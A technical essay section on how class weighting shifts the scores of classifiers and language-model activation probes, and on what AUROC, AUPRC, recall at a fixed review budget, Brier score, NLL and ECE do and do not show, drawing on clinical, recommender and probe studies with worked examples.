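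Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested resampling and list loss weighting among the methods that still need study. This matters little for logistic regression, because oversampling and weighting have the same target. Piccininni and colleagues simulated data in two ways and also used records from the International Stroke Trial. Models trained on artificially balanced data were very poorly calibrated. Correcting for the resampling with their formula generally improved calibration without changing AUROC, for both tree-based models and logistic regressions.

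*Tipping the Balance* extends the evidence to ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with a wider range of models. The typical change in AUROC was −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. In one case, undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. But the same model became worse at keeping false alarms out of its highest scores, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

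The study didn't compare its calibration intercepts with log w, but the comparison is easy to make from the published class shares. The table gives the predicted intercept next to the observed ones for seven of the models.

| Model and outcome | Prevalence | −log w | Original data | Oversampled | Undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 | −0.63 |
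| Logistic regression, elevated ketones | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 |
| Logistic regression, coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Neural network, self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
| AutoGluon (automated model selection), undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | −3.18 | 0.20 | −1.36 | −3.51 |
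| Gradient boosting, death within 48 hours | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 |

The three logistic regressions follow the formula to within 0.1. In the last two rows, oversampling produced less than half the predicted shift, but undersampling produced all of it. A likely explanation is that these flexible models nearly separated their training classes, so repeating the positives had little effect, as in Byrd and Lipton's networks. Undersampling removes negatives altogether, so its effect doesn't disappear in the same way.

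### Experiments with loss weights

Studies that change the loss itself are rarer. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (Goto, 2026) compared pairs of models that were identical except for the class weights. The models scored 24 products for Santander bank customers and 4,000 grocery products for Instacart users, with a separate weight for each product. Some of the Santander weights were in the millions.

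Goto measured how much of the intended log w shift each model produced, which was possible only for products where no score had reached exactly 1. For boosted trees, the median shift was 98% of log w on Santander, based on just 5 of the 24 products, and 88% on Instacart. For a neural network on Instacart, it was 106%. A second estimate, on a larger set of products, gave only 78% for boosted trees on Santander and 50% on Instacart.

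On the remaining products, many scores had rounded to exactly 1. In standard single precision, a score rounds to 1 once its logit exceeds about 17.3, so all the cases beyond that point are tied. About 17% of the weighted boosted-tree scores on Santander and 19% on Instacart had rounded to 1. A weighted probe with a weak penalty could produce the same ties, and storing its logits instead of its scores avoids them.

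In three of Goto's four pairs, weighting lowered the average AUROC within a product, from 0.824 to 0.793, from 0.847 to 0.789 and from 0.670 to 0.636. In the fourth, the Instacart neural network, weighting raised it from 0.424 to 0.836. That network had learned nothing useful without class weighting, so weighting can help when training otherwise fails. A linear probe with a convex loss shouldn't need this help if the optimiser runs to convergence, but a probe that is itself a small neural network might.

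Goto also cites *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), which appears to contradict much of the evidence so far. It reports that class weighting leaves calibration nearly intact when there are fewer than 70 negatives per positive. Liu tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets and measured calibration by ECE, the average gap between scores and observed frequencies over ten bins. Balanced class weights raised the mean ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the training data, not from rebalancing the loss, and recommends class weighting to people who want calibrated probabilities.

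This is poor advice for logistic probes. Both of Liu's models are ensembles of decision trees, and Liu let the random forest's trees grow until nearly every leaf contained a single class. A leaf with only positives gives a score of 1 whatever their weight, so class weights can affect the result only through the choice of splits. Logistic regression has no such leaves, and in the running example, where the ratio is 49, balanced weighting raises the ECE of a perfectly calibrated probe from 0 to 0.36.

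The datasets also cover little of the range "below 70". Four have ratios between 1.9 and 3.2, and the fifth has a ratio of 70.1. In one of the four, weighting raised the ECE from 0.022 to 0.039, an increase that isn't visible in the average. Goto describes the results for one boosted-tree learner on mildly imbalanced data as in line with Liu's, but those results are about ranking products for a user, and some other learners gave different results on the same data. Liu's finding is credible for tree ensembles, but I see no reason to extend it to probes.

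Liu's experiment also gives the AUROC figures most favourable to rebalancing. Class weights raised the mean across five datasets from 0.850 to 0.861, and SMOTE raised it to 0.867. These gains are small, but they are a reason not to assume that weighting never improves the ranking.

Undersampling harmed calibration far more. On the dataset with a ratio of 70, it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set having only about 50 cases, because a random subsample of the same size gave almost the same ECE. But that subsample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of losing data from the effect of changing the prevalence. The change in prevalence alone could easily explain the result, since a model that learned nothing from balanced data would score every case near 0.5 and have an ECE of about 0.49 here.

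### Does recalibration repair the damage?

Recalibration means fitting a map from scores to probabilities on labelled data. Liu reports that a single recalibration step eliminates the damage, and the mean ECE of the SMOTE models did fall from 0.061 to 0.021 or 0.025, depending on the method. But Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, whose calibration was only slightly worse than the baseline to begin with, and not the undersampled models, which needed it most. Recalibration also made the ranking worse. The AUROC of the SMOTE models fell from 0.867 to about 0.847, partly because Liu had to set aside 30% of the training data. Liu plays down this drop by comparing the recalibrated models with the original ones.

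Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, found that recalibration did not always work. They simulated 18 scenarios with event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, and trained six learning algorithms with each of four resampling methods and with no correction. In every scenario, the models trained without a correction were calibrated at least as well as those trained with one. They gave the two classes different variances, so the true logit contains squared terms that a linear logistic regression can't represent. This makes the simulation a harder and more realistic test than one where the logistic model is correct.

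I would give Carriero and colleagues more weight on this question, because they covered more kinds of models and corrections. The two results are compatible. A map from scores to probabilities can correct a shift or an excessive spread, but it can't restore an order that the model never learned or separate tied cases. In the study by Van den Goorbergh and colleagues, refitting only the intercept on the original training data brought the median calibration intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in all but one scenario. In that scenario, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events for 24 predictors, and the unpenalised regression failed to converge because the classes were separable. The ridge regression didn't have this problem.

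When labels are available, measuring the shift is safer than assuming it. In Goto's Santander results, each product had its own weight, so comparing scores across products made the ranking much worse. Comparing probes trained with different class weights would cause the same problem. Subtracting each product's log w recovered only 5% of the lost ranking quality. Fitting one constant per product on labelled data recovered 90%, and a flexible increasing map recovered 97%.

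Liu similarly found that the formula didn't help the SMOTE models, whose ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu blames SMOTE's synthetic examples, which do break the formula's assumptions. But boosted trees may also have produced less than the full shift, in which case subtracting all of log w would overcorrect.

### What weighting can still offer, and what carries over to probes

The most dependable benefit of weighting is making 0.5 a usable cutoff. In the clinical studies, moving the cutoff of an unweighted model worked equally well, but some pipelines make the cutoff hard to change. Weighting is also a simple baseline that is hard to beat with more elaborate methods. Intharah and colleagues reviewed 25 years of SMOTE variants for tabular data and found no evidence that they beat a strong learner with class weights and a tuned cutoff.

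None of these experiments used activations from a language model. The simulated clinical models had between 3 and 24 predictors and often hundreds of events, while a probe may have thousands of coordinates and ten positives. The error should be in the same direction for probes, since extra weight on positives raises scores in both settings, but its size is much less certain. A probe with few coordinates and many examples of each class should have a shift close to log w, as the logistic regressions did. If a probe separates its training classes, the penalty will affect the shift, and overfitting will probably make the logits too extreme.

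I would be more cautious about carrying over the finding that weighting doesn't improve the ranking. With few positives and many coordinates, the choice of penalty can matter a lot, and weighting changes the penalty's effective strength, so it could make the ranking better or worse. A builder can check by training the probe with and without weighting, tuning the penalty for each, and comparing the AUROC on the same held-out cases. If those cases include only a few dozen positives, a difference of 0.01 is probably noise.

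## What do AUROC and AUPRC measure, and what do they leave out?

AUROC and AUPRC both measure how well a probe ranks positives above negatives, so neither changes when class weighting adds log w to every logit. If positives become rarer, AUROC stays the same but AUPRC falls. Both average over many thresholds, most of which would never be used, so two probes with the same area can perform very differently at the threshold in use. If a probe feeds a review queue, a more useful measure is the share of all positives that it ranks high enough to be reviewed.

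### Building the two curves

Both curves come from sorting the cases from highest score to lowest and moving a cutoff down the list. The counts of positives and negatives above each cutoff are used to calculate precision, recall and the false positive rate (the share of all negatives that are above the cutoff). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

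In the running example, the probe gives one score to the 1,000 cases in group A and a lower one to the 9,000 cases in group B, so a threshold can only flag no cases, group A alone, or all cases.

| Flagged cases | Positives | Negatives | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Group A | 110 | 890 | 55% | 9.1% | 11% |
| Everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

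Joining the three ROC points with straight lines gives an area of 0.730. This equals the share of the 1,960,000 positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with ties counted as half. The positive scores higher in 50.0% of the pairs, ties in 45.9%, and scores lower in 4.1%. Random scores would give an area of 0.5.

Average precision, the usual way to calculate AUPRC, multiplies the precision at each cut by the recall gained there and adds up the results. This gives 0.55 × 0.11 + 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.070. Random scores would give about 0.02, which is the prevalence.

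Joining the points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines gives the wrong precision between them. If a reviewer took all of group A and a random half of group B, she would find 155 positives among 5,500 cases, a precision of 2.8%, but the midpoint of a straight line between the last two points would be 6.5%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give the formula for the correct curve in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. The area under that curve is 0.077 in this example, compared with 0.090 using straight lines. The difference is this large only because the example has two distinct scores. The two areas are nearly equal when almost every case has its own score.

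### Why the log w shift leaves both areas unchanged

The curves depend only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change them. Each threshold on the old scores has a matching threshold on the new scores that flags the same cases, so all the counts in the table stay the same. Adding log w to the logit is such a transformation, so balanced weighting leaves the running example's AUROC at 0.730 and its average precision at 0.070.

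A high AUROC or AUPRC is therefore no evidence that the scores are probabilities. If a weighted probe has a different AUROC from an unweighted one, their coefficients must differ, since the shift does not affect AUROC.

This is true only if the builder computes the areas from the scores, not from the yes/no labels that a cut at 0.5 produces. In the running example, the unweighted probe labels every case negative, so its labels have an AUROC of 0.5, while the weighted probe's labels have an AUROC of 0.730. A builder who made this mistake would conclude that weighting had greatly improved the ranking.

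Converting scores to yes/no labels loses information even when the threshold is sensible. Gulati and Wunder compared their probes with a language model's judgments of its own answers. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's yes/no verdicts had an AUROC of 0.582, while the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of 0.873.

### Prevalence changes AUPRC but not AUROC

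The recall and the false positive rate each describe a single class, so they stay the same if negatives become more common but are otherwise similar. Precision mixes the two classes. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives it from Bayes' rule. With recall R, false positive rate F and prevalence π,

precision = πR / (πR + (1−π)F).

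If the builder reweights the test set so that both classes count equally, by counting each positive 49 times, AUROC is still 0.730. But precision rises from 0.11 to 0.858 for group A and from 0.02 to 0.5 for flagging everyone. Average precision is now 0.55 × 0.858 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.70, ten times as high as before. So although the shift caused by class weights in the training loss doesn't affect AUPRC, using the same weights in the evaluation can change it greatly.

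Reports of AUPRC should therefore include the test set's prevalence. Dividing AUPRC by its chance level doesn't make the values comparable, since the ratio is 3.5 before the reweighting and 1.4 after it.

Gulati and Wunder's probe for errors by Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.879 and an average precision of 0.498. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.865 and 0.867. The probes ranked errors about equally well, but Gemma's error rate was 6.1% and Llama's was 49.4%.

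AUROC is stable only if the cases within each class stay similar. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search for microRNA genes on two datasets. The negatives were shuffled sequences of real microRNAs in the first and candidate RNAs from a worm genome in the second. One program, MiRFinder, had an AUROC of 0.992 on the first dataset and 0.772 on the second. Shuffled sequences are probably easier to reject, and a probe builder who writes artificial negatives could get a similarly inflated AUROC.

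Gulati and Wunder's probes also did worse when they were trained on one mathematics benchmark and tested on the other. Their AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of probes trained on the target benchmark. The model's own judgment, which needs no training, beat the transferred probe in five of six comparisons. The runs on the two benchmarks also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and in the maximum answer length, so the change in mathematics problems may not account for the whole drop.

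### Which area suits rare events?

Suppose one input in a thousand is harmful, and a probe flags 80% of the harmful inputs with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million inputs, it flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so its precision is only 7.4%.

If the probe could make no finer distinctions than this, its AUROC would be 0.895. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.08% would raise precision to 50%, which would help the reviewers a lot. But AUROC would rise only to 0.900, while average precision would rise from 0.06 to 0.40.

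People usually argue for precision-recall curves using cases like this. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) points out that a small false positive rate can still mean many false positives among the flagged cases. It uses a measure based on the recall achievable while the share of flags that are false stays under a limit.

Saito and Rehmsmeier give the best-known version of the argument. They simulated 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, with two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8. Only one of them was good at putting positives at the very top of the list. Their score distributions imply the following expected numbers of false positives.

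| Positives caught | False positives, strong at the top | False positives, weak at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 260 |
| 50% | 625 | 1,591 |
| 95% | 8,145 | 5,271 |

The first classifier, which most reviewers would want, has a much higher AUPRC (about 0.51) than the second (about 0.23). But the last row shows that the second is better for someone who has to catch nearly every positive. The two ROC curves cross at a recall of about 72%.

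Which tool scores best can also depend on the measure. On the worm dataset, where 0.8% of the candidates were real microRNAs, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC (0.106, against 0.054 for RNAmicro).

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that AUPRC is better when positives are rare. They argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, F(t) the false positive rate with the cut at t, and Q(t) the share of all cases above t. They show that

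AUROC = 1 − average of F(t), and

AUPRC = 1 − (1−π) × average of F(t)/Q(t).

Dividing by Q(t) makes false positives near the top of the list count for more, because few cases are above a high cut.

Suppose a ranked list of ten cases has two positives, in second and tenth place. Its AUROC is 0.4375 and its average precision is 0.35. Swapping the first two cases or the last two moves a positive above a negative, and either swap raises AUROC to 0.5. But swapping the first two raises average precision to 0.60, while swapping the last two raises it only to 0.36.

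McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher-scored mistake always raises AUPRC by more than correcting a lower-scored one. This is slightly too strong for average precision. If a list has five negatives, then five positives, then a negative and a positive, correcting the lower mistake raises average precision more. The gain from a correction is proportional to the precision at that point divided by the number of cases above it, so the theorem holds whenever precision falls as the cut moves down. Precision normally falls this way for a useful probe, and the exception doesn't weaken their main argument.

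They recommend AUROC for comparing models whose eventual use is unknown, and for screening where a missed case is very harmful. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top of the list matters, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules to test. However, the corrections that reduce misses in screening are at the bottom of the list, and AUROC gives them no more weight than corrections at the top.

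McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing changes to the ranking by AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In one version, it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. The evidence from four public datasets is weaker. The bias towards the higher-prevalence group tended to grow with the difference in prevalence, but the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences. If a probe monitors several kinds of misuse, choosing it by AUPRC could similarly sacrifice performance on the rarest kinds.

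In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for imbalanced data, still argues that AUPRC is more informative, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier.

Two later papers from 2024 defend AUROC. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues use a simulation and a case study to argue that people who prefer precision-recall curves misinterpret how they differ from ROC curves. Van Calster and colleagues write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". In their view, AUPRC mixes the quality of the ranking with an unstated judgment about how much each kind of error matters, because it ignores true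 negatives. They also accept that AUROC is an incomplete measure, and that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

AUROC is still valid when positives are rare, as its defenders argue. It measures the chance that a positive outranks a negative, and the 7.4% example misleads only readers who expect AUROC to predict precision. But when a monitor's reviewers see only the highest scores, Saito and Rehmsmeier's concern about the top of the list is more relevant than an average over all pairs. AUPRC addresses that concern only roughly, because it doesn't account for how many cases the reviewers can read.

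### Recall at a fixed review budget

Gulati and Wunder make the connection between AUROC and review budgets exact. Suppose reviewers can read a share m of all cases, and they start with those most likely to be positive. The flagged share consists of positives and negatives, so

m = πR + (1−π)F.

As the budget grows from nothing to everything, the average of R over m has two parts. The average of R over its own range is 1/2, and the average of R over F is AUROC, so

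average recall over all budgets = π/2 + (1−π) × AUROC.

In the running example, this average is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.730 = 0.725. A budget of 80% counts as much in it as a budget of 5%, even if the reviewers could never read 80% of the cases. Budgets of 5% or less contribute under 1% of the total.

Gulati and Wunder tested whether this matters in practice with three open models, each on GSM8K and MATH. Each model solved a problem and then judged its own answer. Gulati and Wunder compared the model's probability of "yes" with the output of a probe trained on activations from the same judging step, and counted how many wrong answers each method caught.

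On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B got 107 of 1,319 problems wrong. The probe's AUROC was 0.858 and the judge's was 0.873, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.048 to +0.017, so there was no reason to prefer the probe on AUROC alone. But with a budget to review 5% of the answers, or 66, the probe caught about 43 of the errors and the judge about 33, a difference of 9.3 percentage points in recall. Of the unreviewed answers, 5.1% would be wrong with the probe and 5.9% with the judge.

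Average precision did reflect this difference, at 0.538 for the probe and 0.419 for the judge. This supports using AUPRC when only the top of the list matters. But the probe's advantage disappeared at larger budgets, and by 20% the data no longer showed which method was better. A builder could not find the budget where this happens from either AUROC or AUPRC.

A clear lead in AUROC can also come with a small lead at a fixed budget. For the same model on MATH, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888 and the judge had 0.848. At a 5% budget, the probe caught 17.0% of the errors and the judge caught 15.7%, a difference of 1.3 points. Across all six combinations of model and benchmark, the probe caught more errors than the judge at a 5% budget, with gains between 1.3 and 22.5 points.

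These comparisons favour the probe in one respect, because Gulati and Wunder trained it on thousands of labelled answers and the judge needed none. The intervals reflect only the choice of test problems, not the variation that retraining the probe would add.

If reviewers read a share b of the cases and positives make up a larger share π, recall can't exceed b/π. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, where 49.4% of the answers were wrong, no method could catch more than 10.1% of the errors by sending 5% of the answers to review. The probe caught 10.1%, so nearly every answer it sent was wrong, even though its recall looks poor. The error rate among the unreviewed answers, π(1−R)/(1−b), where R is recall, shows what review achieved, but it also depends on prevalence. Recall and this error rate are therefore best used to compare methods on the same cases.

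A good ranking of errors may not be the right ranking for interventions other than review. In another experiment, Gulati and Wunder sent the 10% of problems with the lowest scores back to the model, which attempted each one five more times and took a majority vote. Choosing the problems by the probe's scores instead of the judge's raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by 1.22 points, but made no difference for Gemma 3. Retrying doesn't fix every wrong answer, and it makes some correct ones wrong. When Llama retried every GSM8K problem, it corrected 120 answers but got 28 wrong that it had previously got right.

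### Fixing the false positive rate instead

A builder who doesn't know the deployment prevalence can report recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. This recall doesn't change with prevalence, and the builder can set the threshold using only negatives, which are usually plentiful. For rare events, it is also close to recall at a fixed budget. In the example with one harmful input in a thousand, a false positive rate of 1% means flagging 1.08% of the traffic. The builder can then estimate precision by putting an estimated prevalence into Sameni's formula.

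The number of false alarms that reviewers can handle should determine the false positive rate. Van Calster and colleagues object to the reverse approach, in which someone demands at least 90% recall because missing cases sounds unacceptable. Depending on the model and the prevalence, meeting that demand can require very different thresholds, some of which would produce far more false alarms than anyone would accept. They also reject the partial AUROC, the area under only the acceptable part of the ROC curve, partly because it loses the AUROC's simple interpretation as a comparison of pairs.

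Small test sets are a bigger problem for recall at a fixed false positive rate or budget than for AUROC and AUPRC. With 1,000 negatives, a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on a single case. Recall is also uncertain when there are few positives. Gemma 3 made 80 errors on GSM8K, and the probe caught 39 of them at a 5% budget. That is a recall of 49%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 60% by the method Gulati and Wunder use. To compare two probes on the same cases, they resample the cases and recompute both recalls on each resample, because the choice of test cases affects both probes.

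A threshold chosen on the training data may flag a different share of the test data, so a comparison at fixed thresholds can give one method more reviews than the other. Gulati and Wunder first matched the methods by precision on the training data, but dropped this approach because the match didn't hold on the test data. Their final comparison gives both methods the same number of reviews.

### Tied scores

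The invariance of the areas breaks down when many large logits round to a score of exactly 1, because those cases are then tied.

Ties are especially harmful at small budgets. In the running example, suppose reviewers have time for 500 cases, and all 1,000 cases in group A have the same score. If the file lists the group's positives first, a simple sort will put all 110 in the queue, and recall will be 55%. If it lists them last, the queue will contain only negatives, and recall will be 0%. Gulati and Wunder avoid this dependence on file order by reporting the expected result of choosing at random among tied cases, which here is 55 positives, or a recall of 27.5%.

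Scores can cluster near 0 or 1 without being tied. In Gulati and Wunder's data, between 68% and 96% of the judge's probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, but at most two answers were tied at the 5% cut because the stored numbers differed in later digits. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place would have merged most of them into two groups.

Scores saturated in Goto's weighted boosted trees, which recommended Instacart products. On average, 774 of the 4,000 products scored exactly 1 for each user. Every user had at least seven such products, so the sort's tie order determined the whole list of seven recommendations.

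### Pooling scores from different probes

Adding log w preserves the order only if every case gets the same w. Suppose a builder trains one probe for cyberattacks on data with 10% positives and another for biological weapons on data with 0.1% positives. Balanced weighting gives their positives weights of 9 and 999. A prompt with a 50% chance of involving a cyberattack gets a score of 0.90 from the first probe, and a prompt with a 2% chance of involving biological weapons gets 0.95 from the second. A single review queue sorted by score would put the second prompt first. That order may be right if biological weapons are much more dangerous, but here it results only from the class counts in the training data.

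In general, if two cases have true logits a > b and their probes have weights w₁ and w₂, the weighted scores reverse the order when a − b < log w₂ − log w₁. Neither probe's own AUROC reveals this reversal.

Goto measured the effect on the Santander bank data by checking whether the products a customer went on to acquire appeared near the top of a list of seven. Without class weights, boosted trees scored 0.808 on this measure, where 1 is a perfect list. With a separate balanced weight for each product, they scored 0.117. Listing the most popular products would have scored 0.535. Yet the average AUROC within a product fell by only 0.03.

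The log w shift explains only part of this drop. When Goto added log w to the logits of the unweighted trees, the score fell to 0.646, which accounts for 23% of the total drop. The rest came from ties and other differences between the trained trees and the formula. For a neural network on the same data, the shift alone accounted for 98% of the drop.

Applying the same increasing function to every product's scores can't repair the order, because an increasing function never reverses the order of two scores. One such function brought the weighted trees back only to 0.261, and it did so by changing how the sort handled ties. Each product needs its own correction. Each probe in a shared queue does too, unless all the probes were trained with the same weight and it shifted their scores in the same way.

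The damage is sometimes smaller. Goto repeated the experiment on 11 public datasets with five learning methods, including logistic regression. With balanced weights, the model lost more than half its score in 8 of the 55 combinations, seven of them on two datasets with hundreds of labels. A monitor with a few probes and similar class counts might lose little. But the effect depends on the differences between the weights, so a builder who adds a probe for a much rarer event to an existing queue should check the combined order as well as the new probe's AUROC.

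## What do the Brier score, NLL and ECE show about a weighted probe?

On data with the natural share of positives, a weighted probe does badly on the Brier score, NLL and ECE because its scores are too high. In the running example, it does worse than a constant prediction. Subtracting log w from its logits makes it do better than the constant, so the poor values mostly reflect the class weight rather than what the probe has learned. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same uncorrected scores look perfectly calibrated.

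### Three formulas and three predictors

Suppose a test set has N cases, and case i has a score sᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)².

NLL is the unweighted cross-entropy from training, averaged over the test cases:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log sᵢ + (1−yᵢ) log(1−sᵢ)].

ECE requires sorting the cases into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. If bin b has n_b cases with an average score of s̄_b, and a share ȳ_b of them are positive, then

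ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |s̄_b − ȳ_b|.

Lower is better for all three. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas for the Brier score and ECE to evaluate probes that estimate whether a language model's forecast is correct. Some authors sum the squared errors for both classes, which doubles the Brier score, so Brier scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

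In the running example, the weighted probe gives group A a score of 0.858. The squared error is 0.020 for each positive in that group and 0.737 for each negative. Since 890 of the group's 1,000 cases are negative, its average squared error is 0.658. The average for group B is 0.113, and weighting the two averages by group size gives a Brier score of 0.167. The table compares the weighted probe with a constant prediction equal to the prevalence and with the true group probabilities. Subtracting log 49 from the weighted probe's logits also gives those true probabilities.

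| Predictor | Score in A | Score in B | Brier | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weighted scores | 0.858 | 0.331 | 0.167 | 0.544 | 0.364 | 0.730 |
| Constant 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.5 |
| True group probabilities | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.0187 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.730 |

The raw scores have a Brier score more than eight times that of the constant forecast. They are worse forecasts for this population because they greatly overstate the number of positives. But the first and third rows describe the same probe and differ only by a constant added to the logit.

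Many papers report ECE together with AUROC or accuracy. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) object that such a pair doesn't show which of two systems is better when the two measures disagree. They recommend strictly proper scores such as NLL and the Brier score, which combine calibration and discrimination in one number. Here the constant has the better ECE and the weighted probe has the better AUROC. The constant also has the better NLL and Brier score, and it is the right choice if nobody can change the probe's outputs. A builder who can change them should compare the predictors after correcting the shift, when the probe scores better.

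### The same scores on a balanced test set

Probe builders often test on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Counting each positive in the running example 49 times imitates such a test set. The share of positives in each of the two groups then equals the group's weighted score, so the ECE is 0. The weighted scores have a Brier score of 0.189 and an NLL of 0.562, compared with 0.25 and 0.693 for a constant prediction of 50%.

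All of this is correct for a population in which half the cases are positive. In a deployment where 2% are positive, the same scores have an ECE of 0.364. The corrected scores of 0.11 and 0.01 are the right probabilities for that deployment, but they have an ECE of 0.458 on the balanced test set. A builder who used this test set to choose between the raw and corrected scores would therefore choose the raw ones, which are wrong for the deployment.

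It is possible to estimate the deployment values from a balanced test set. Ferrer and Ramos point out that both proper scores can be written with the class shares as explicit factors, which the user can then set to the shares expected in deployment. For the Brier score this is

Brier = π × B₁ + (1−π) × B₀,

where B₁ and B₀ are the mean squared errors among positives and negatives. The weighted probe has B₁ = 0.212 and B₀ = 0.167, which gives 0.189 for π = 0.5 and 0.167 for π = 0.02. The method assumes that positives in the test set resemble positives in deployment, and likewise for negatives.

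### Separating calibration from discrimination

Sarfati and colleagues describe the Brier score, along with ECE, as a check on whether confidence matches accuracy. This is incomplete, because the Brier score also depends on how well the scores separate the classes. Take a group of cases that all have the score s, and let a fraction p of them be positive. Their mean squared error is

p(1−s)² + (1−p)s² = (s−p)² + p(1−p).

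The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when s = p. The second is the error that would remain after replacing the score with the observed frequency. It is small when the probe sorts cases into groups that are nearly all positive or nearly all negative.

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the averages of these terms calibration loss and refinement loss. It credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that every proper score splits this way. For NLL, the calibration term is p log(p/s) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−s)), and the remaining term is the NLL of p itself.

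A split published by Murphy in 1973 goes one step further. It compares the remaining loss with the loss of a constant forecast equal to the prevalence, which gives

loss = calibration part − discrimination part + baseline.

In the running example the parts are as follows.

| Measure and predictor | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, raw weighted scores | 0.1488 | 0.0009 | 0.0196 | 0.1675 |
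| Brier, constant 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Brier, true probabilities | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0196 | 0.0187 |
| NLL, raw weighted scores | 0.459 | 0.013 | 0.098 | 0.544 |
| NLL, constant 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| NLL, true probabilities | 0 | 0.013 | 0.098 | 0.085 |

Class weighting adds a large calibration error to a probe's Brier score and NLL but does not change the discrimination part of either score. The calibration error is so large that the total score no longer shows how well the probe separates the classes.

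Murphy's formula is only informative when many cases share the same score. A probe gives almost every case its own score, and a group with one case is always 0% or 100% positive, so the formula would count the probe's entire loss as miscalibration. Researchers therefore put the scores into bins first, but the formula's terms then depend on the choice of bins and no longer add up exactly to the loss.

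*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) replaces the bins with a monotone refit, which finds the probabilities that fit the test labels best without ever decreasing as the score rises. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm computes them by sorting the cases by score and merging neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose six cases, from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second case is positive and the third is negative, so the algorithm merges them into a block in which the share of positives is 1/2. This is higher than the 0 that follows, so the fourth case joins the block and the share falls to 1/3. The resulting probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

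The calibration part is the loss of the original scores minus the loss of the refitted ones. The discrimination part is the loss of the constant minus the loss of the refitted scores. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that neither part can be negative and that the split is exact for any proper score. The split agrees with Murphy's when scores repeat and the frequencies rise with the score, as in the running example. The same refit is the best monotone one for every proper score, so NLL and the Brier score don't need separate refits.

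The refit uses only the order of the cases, so adding log w doesn't change a probe's discrimination part as long as the shift creates no new ties.

Their data include a forecast with a problem like the weighted probe's. They compared four methods of predicting next-day rain in Niamey, Niger, on 86 days in the summer of 2016. The ensemble forecast from the European weather centre, which they describe as world-leading, had the worst Brier score (0.266). Always forecasting the average frequency of rain would have scored 0.244. The ensemble's discrimination part was 0.044, the second best of the four, but its calibration part was 0.066, compared with 0.017 to 0.022 for the other three methods.

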